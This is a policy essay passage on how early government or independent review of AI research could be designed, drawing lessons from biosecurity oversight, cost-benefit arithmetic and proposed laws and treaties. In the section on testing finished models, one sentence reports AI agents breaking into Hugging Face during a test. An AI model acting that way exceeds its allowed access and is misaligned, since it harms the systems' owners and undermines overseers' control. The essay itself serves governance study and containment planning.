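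The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could see research before it produced a finished model, and a limit on growth could affect what a company did next. Officials would still need a way to measure that growth, the problem behind the dispute over OpenAI's perplexity proposal. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the company would make about as much progress in that time as it would have made in three years at the old rate.

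## How should early review of AI research be built, given this record?

Under most current schemes, the company doing the research also decides whether it is too dangerous. A stronger scheme could take roughly four forms: testing finished models without reviewing the research, having researchers declare their own risky projects and auditing the declarations, sending projects that meet set criteria to an independent board, or banning some research outright. Biologists have tried all four in some form. How well each would work for AI depends heavily on how much harm false alarms do and how much harm is prevented by catching a dangerous project, so it helps to start with a rough calculation.

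### When would review pay for itself?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers screen 10,000 AI projects a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous. They catch 90% of the hazardous projects, and each catch averts half of the harm, because someone else may do the same work later. They also flag 5% of the harmless projects, and each false alarm costs $200,000 in delay and paperwork. Running the system costs $20 million.

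The reviewers catch 9 of the 10 hazardous projects, which prevents as much harm as 4.5 such projects would have caused. They also raise about 500 false alarms, which cost $100 million and bring the total cost to $120 million. Review is worth its cost if an average hazardous project would do more than about $27 million in harm, which is the total cost divided by 4.5.

In general, let *N* be the number of projects, *h* the share that are hazardous, *s* the share of those that reviewers catch, *a* the share of harm that a catch averts, *f* the share of harmless projects flagged, *c* the cost of each false alarm and *R* the running cost. The break-even loss per hazardous project is

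*L* = (*N*(1 − *h*)*fc* + *R*) / (*Nhsa*).

| Change to one input | Break-even loss per hazardous project |
|---|---|
| None | $27 million |
| Reviewers flag 0.5% of harmless projects, not 5% | $7 million |
| Reviewers flag 20% of harmless projects | $93 million |
| Reviewers catch 30% of hazardous projects, not 90% | $80 million |
| Each catch averts 5% of the harm, not half | $266 million |
| Each false alarm costs $2 million, not $200,000 | $226 million |

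False alarms account for five-sixths of the cost in the basic case, so a trigger that produces fewer of them would save far more than a cheaper office. Catching all ten hazardous projects instead of nine would lower the break-even figure only to $24 million. The $200,000 figure is probably too low for a leading AI company, because delaying a large training run by a month could cost it much more.

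The calculation also leaves out research that nobody proposes because review looks like too much trouble. If researchers dropped 1% of the harmless projects, and each would have been worth $1 million, society would lose another $100 million and the break-even figure would rise to $49 million. Critics who worry that review discourages research are right that this loss could rival all the visible costs, though nobody has measured it well, even in biology.

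Catastrophic losses make the result hard to use. If the feared harm is a disaster costing $10 trillion, review pays for itself as long as an average hazardous project has more than about a 1 in 375,000 chance of causing it. Review is therefore worth its cost if the chance is 1 in 100,000 but not if it is 1 in a million, and nobody can tell those chances apart for a kind of accident that has never happened. A regulator can also justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) warn in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* that regulators may use overly simple cost-benefit reasoning in this way to rationalize excessive regulation.

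The arithmetic is more useful for comparing two review designs than for deciding whether to have review at all. If both catch the same number of hazardous projects, the one with fewer false alarms is better, however much harm a disaster would do. If a looser trigger catches more, the extra catches cost money. Suppose a strict trigger catches 5 of the 10 hazardous projects and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, while a loose one catches 9 and flags 5%. The loose trigger costs $90 million more, and its four extra catches avert the harm of two projects, so it is worth having only if an average hazardous project would do more than $45 million of harm.

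### Testing finished models only

This design is attractive because it produces few false alarms. Reviewers don't have to guess what a training method might lead to or recognize the next transformer paper, and researchers can pursue any idea they like. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) favors something like it for AI systems that carry out scientific research. The paper supports developing these systems faster, but also calls for evaluations before deployment, organized attempts to provoke misuse, and limits on access to dangerous abilities.

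Biologists' experience supports running tests when they are safe. The experiments on polyoma DNA and botulinum toxin settled questions that years of debate could not have settled.

But testing happens only after the work is done, as NSABB's reviews of the 1918 and H5N1 papers did, although AI developers can at least restrict access to a finished model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it and for what, as well as training. This requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training alone.

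Testing is still the minimum, because it catches what every forecast missed. Companies should test a model before their own staff use it heavily, not just before release, and outsiders should repeat the most important tests. Neither change would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, since that happened during a test, so hazardous tests also need a containment plan approved by someone outside the team.

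### Self-declaration with audits

Researchers know their own projects best, and a short questionnaire takes little time. No board could read every experiment at a large AI company, so the people involved have to do some of the sorting themselves. Stanford's pilot also suggests that asking researchers about risks can change what they do.

People declare only the dangers they recognize, and the toxicity specialists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not recognized the danger in their own work. A form can make this worse. Sam Weiss Evans (2022), in *Presentation to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, argued that the narrow definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) encourages people to think that anything outside it raises no security concern. He called the result "compliance, not curiosity". An AI researcher who correctly answers "no" to ten questions about weapons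 may stop thinking about what else the method could do.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, advised the White House in *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) to make institutions rather than individual researchers responsible for identifying risky biology research, partly because laboratories often do not follow the procedure they proposed for identifying it. In AI, the institution is usually a company that wants the project to succeed, so the same change would help with carelessness without addressing self-interest.

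An independent reviewer inside the process can help with both. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that a RAND research center built for its own biosecurity work. Staff assess each project before, during and after the research. They rate the probability and impact of harm on five-point scales, which together place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. No-risk projects can proceed freely, and the center may halt critical-risk ones. A separate review entity checks that different teams judge consistently. The repeated assessments suit AI research well, because a project may look harmless until an early result comes in. The scales are less trustworthy, since experienced reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study gave the same project ratings that spanned nearly all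 of a similar scale.

Auditors need a random sample of the work declared harmless to learn how often declarations are wrong, but random audits alone would rarely catch a hazardous project. If researchers failed to declare 4 hazardous projects out of nearly 10,000 each year, a random audit of 5% would find, on average, one every five years. To catch hidden hazards, auditors should also concentrate on the projects most likely to contain them, such as large training runs or work on agents that can attack computers. The Institute for Progress suggests publishing the findings of spot audits without naming the institutions, so that others can learn from them.

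Honest researchers also need someone to ask whether a project requires review. If they face a penalty for wrongly deciding "no" and a long delay after deciding "yes", they have good reason to drop a borderline project. The Institute for Progress proposes a help desk that can consult experts, and a way to report problems anonymously without blame. For AI, the advisers should not pass questions on to the auditors unless someone is in immediate danger. They would also have to protect trade secrets, or companies would tell their staff not to call. A help desk with these protections would probably do more to limit the chilling effect than a promise to apply the rules reasonably.

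### An independent board

In biology, the people who wanted a project have often decided themselves that it needed no further review, as with the Wuhan grant and the mpox experiment. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to take that decision away from them. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. A committee sent it to the full Senate that September, and the legislation tracker Modern Action lists it as still awaiting floor action.

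The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, a separate agency with nine members. Six members, including the executive director, would be life scientists, two would be national security experts, and one would be a biosafety expert. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join. No more than four members could ever have worked for any of five agencies with an interest in the subject, including the Defense Department and the NIH institute that funded the Wuhan grant. The president could remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain the removal to Congress. Agency staff could help with technical questions but could not try to influence a decision about research their own agency funds.

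This board's decisions would be binding, whereas the new panel under the July 2026 policy only makes recommendations. No agency could fund high-risk research unless the board approved it by majority vote, and the board could set the minimum containment and security for the work. It would also make the final decision on what the definitions mean, which would settle disputes like the one over the Boston University hybrid, at least for federally funded work.

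The board could also call in any proposal, even one that no one had flagged, and agencies would notify it at least 30 days before making any life-sciences award. Applicants would declare under penalty of perjury whether their research was high-risk, and agencies would have to check both "yes" and "no" answers. If a project became riskier than expected, the researchers would have to pause within 24 hours.

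The time limits are less well designed. The board would have 120 days to decide, but since the agency could not pay until the board approved, a late decision would amount to a refusal. In an emergency, an agency that had heard nothing after 15 days could fund the work temporarily. The bill lets the board add pathogens and types of research but sets no expiry date for those additions. It offers no confidential advice to applicants who are unsure how to answer, although a knowingly false answer could be a crime. It covers only federally funded work, so it would not have covered the horsepox project. If Congress copied it unchanged for AI, it would exclude nearly all leading research.

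An AI board would therefore need a law that covered certain activities regardless of who funded them, as the select-agent rules do. The select-agent program's record of refusing experiments is also the best evidence for this design. A single board would also apply one standard, though not necessarily a better one. Suppose a quarter of all experts would stop a borderline project. If panels were drawn at random from all experts and decided by majority vote without discussion, a nine-member board would stop the project about one time in twenty, compared with one in ten for a panel of five. The larger board's decisions would be more predictable, but if the minority is right, it would make the wrong decision more often.

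An AI review board would be harder to staff than one in biology. GAO looks for five qualities in bodies that oversee work where accidents are rare but far-reaching: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. In AI, expertise and independence conflict, because many of the people who understand the newest methods work for the leading companies or own shares in them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that governments have struggled to hire AI experts. A board could allow a minority of members with past industry ties, as the Senate bill does for past agency ties, but it should exclude current employees, who would also see their competitors' plans. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a small outside team can learn enough to disagree with a company if it has access to internal data.

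Deciding which projects to review is the hardest part, because a rule loose enough to catch every important paper would also flag much of the field. A board should start with work that has a recognizable hazard, such as training a model on restricted pathogen data or letting agents attack realistic targets. It could add projects whose early results point to danger, for instance when a small model given extra training starts to succeed at a dangerous task. The Institute for Progress recommended measured thresholds of this kind for biology, citing as a model the federal definition of a virulent poultry virus, which rests partly on a standard test score. It also suggested a team of forecasters to estimate the probability of worrying outcomes. Experts forecast the virology test badly, so an AI board should record such estimates and score them against what happens before relying on them much.

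Howard's worry about concentrated power applies here because a large company can afford lawyers and a $200,000 false alarm, but a university group or a new company may not survive one. The rules could exempt small projects unless they involve a named hazard, and the government could pay for reviewing the small projects that aren't exempt. Publishing the reasons for decisions would also help newcomers, who cannot hire someone who has been through the process before. Large companies would still have some advantage, but it would be smaller if only a few dozen projects a year triggered review than if developers needed a general license to train models.

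### Outright limits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Their 2025 draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training and bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

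Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue for it anyway because methods improve so quickly. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations could do in a little over four years what takes 10²⁴ now. The ban would gradually become meaningless unless officials kept lowering the threshold, eventually to the point of monitoring home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the computation needed much faster. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's might need little computing power.

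To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Research is harder to check because developing an idea doesn't require a data center. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with these people. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

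Limits have worked in biology when they were narrow and required little sacrifice, as with the 1974 pause and mirror cells. In both cases, many of the people asking for restraint were giving up their own work. The treaty would ask a much larger group to give up research that many of them think is enormously valuable. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would also mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets, and creating tools that an authoritarian government could abuse.

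The treaty would also be harder to end than the recombinant DNA rules, which NIH could relax after laboratory tests. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when the AI safety field has a track record of several years, experts agree that its methods work, and safeguards against misuse are strong. No single experiment could establish all that, and they expect the halt might last decades.

Whether such a treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, which cannot be estimated from biological cases. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. If the chance is that high, the drawbacks they list are small in comparison. If it is a thousand times lower, the case for the treaty is much weaker but does not disappear, the same difficulty as with the $10 trillion disaster.

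The record bears on limits that one country adopts alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American and Chinese agreement without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. American biology funders have more leverage over work that moves abroad. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, the 2026 policy restricts collaboration with entities in countries whose oversight the head of the funding agency judges inadequate. A government that does not fund AI research lacks this leverage. One country could still forbid a few projects with little legitimate use, since rivals would gain little by taking them over, but a national ban on better training methods would mostly change who discovers them.

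### The details

The table shows how each design might handle the points where biological review most often went wrong. These are judgments based on the record, and no government has tested them for AI.

| Point | Testing finished models | Self-declaration with audits | Independent board | Outright limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model nears a dangerous level of ability | Questionnaire for every sizable project | Named hazards and worrying early results | Named projects with little legitimate use |
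| Private work | Law covers unreleased models | Law gives auditors access | Law applies whoever pays | Law at home, a treaty for rivals |
| Independence | Outsiders repeat key tests | Auditors from outside the company | No current stake in any AI developer | Legislature sets the limit |
| Time limit | Agreed before training ends | Advice within days | 30 days | Quick rulings on disputed cases |
| Work declared harmless | Retest a sample | Random and targeted audits | Power to call in any project | Inspections and whistleblowers |
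| Expiry | Revise levels as defenses improve | Drop questions that find nothing | Triggers lapse after two years unless renewed | Fixed date for a new vote |
| Confidential advice | On what to test | Help desk separate from auditors | Opinion before filing | Ruling on whether a project is covered |

The board's 30-day limit is much shorter than the Senate bill's 120 days, which is longer than the best open-weight model's lag behind the public leaders. If the board missed its deadline, the project should go ahead under containment, with tests before anyone uses the result more widely. That would be reckless for a virus that could infect the person making it, but it is tolerable for most AI research because the developer can stop and examine the model afterwards. The board should be able to extend the deadline once for projects where the experiment itself could do damage.

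Triggers need to expire unless renewed, because AI changes quickly. At the current rate of growth, new computing capacity will be more than six times as large after two years, and a rule meant for a handful of giant projects will cover ordinary ones. Renewal should require evidence from the cases reviewed. A good rule might lapse because the board was busy or a company lobbied against it, so members should have to vote publicly on each renewal.

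A board would also build up a file of the field's most dangerous ideas, which a thief or a hostile government would want. The Senate bill is careless about this. It calls for regular reports giving the name and location of every applicant whose high-risk research the board had ruled on, and everything outside a classified annex would go online. An AI board could publish the number of cases, the general grounds for its decisions and the time they took, and withhold the rest until safeguards existed. Its reviewers could read the most sensitive plans at the company instead of copying them. But outsiders cannot judge a board whose cases they never see, so a small group of cleared auditors who report to the legislature would be a reasonable compromise.

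### Trying several methods and measuring them

Nobody knows whether these choices are right, and biologists have not collected the evidence needed to find out. In *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance*, Evans, Beal and colleagues propose treating each oversight method as an experiment. Whoever runs it would write down its assumptions, state what it should achieve, choose measurements in advance and share what went wrong, including near misses.

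Their main example is iGEM, a student competition that brings together about 6,000 people a year from more than 40 countries. iGEM used to screen teams' genetic sequences for matches with known pathogens. It found that this raised false alarms and missed projects that were worrying for other reasons, so it switched to screening by what a sequence does. In 2016 a team claimed to be building a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population. iGEM worked out what the team had really done, then wrote one of the first policies on gene drives. A competition can change its rules every year and Congress can't, which is a good reason to keep the details of AI review out of statutes.

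The same approach would suit AI companies and funders, which could run different review methods side by side. Real hazards are too rare to show which method is best. If one review team could catch 90% of hazardous projects and another 60%, they would be expected to catch nine and six out of 10, a difference that luck could easily produce. Organizers could mix in test proposals with known answers, such as disguised versions of old projects that turned out to be dangerous and others that did not. With 100 dangerous test cases each, the same teams would catch about 90 and 60, a gap that luck would be very unlikely to produce. The harmless test cases would show the false-alarm rate. Such a trial would measure only whether reviewers recognize the kinds of danger that its organizers had thought of.

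Getting institutions to take part may be the larger obstacle. Evans told NSABB that he and his colleagues had approached more than 50 organizations about how they manage biological risks, and that many were reluctant to share. He also described a project, developed with the FBI, to test for weaknesses in how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The National Security Council shut it down three days before it was to start. AI companies have at least as much to hide from competitors, so a funder or regulator would probably have to make participation a condition of funding or approval. Evans and colleagues also concede that security measures, unlike laboratory experiments, cannot simply fail and be restarted. For the most dangerous projects, organizers could run a new review method alongside the old one and let it add objections but not remove any until it had been shown to work.
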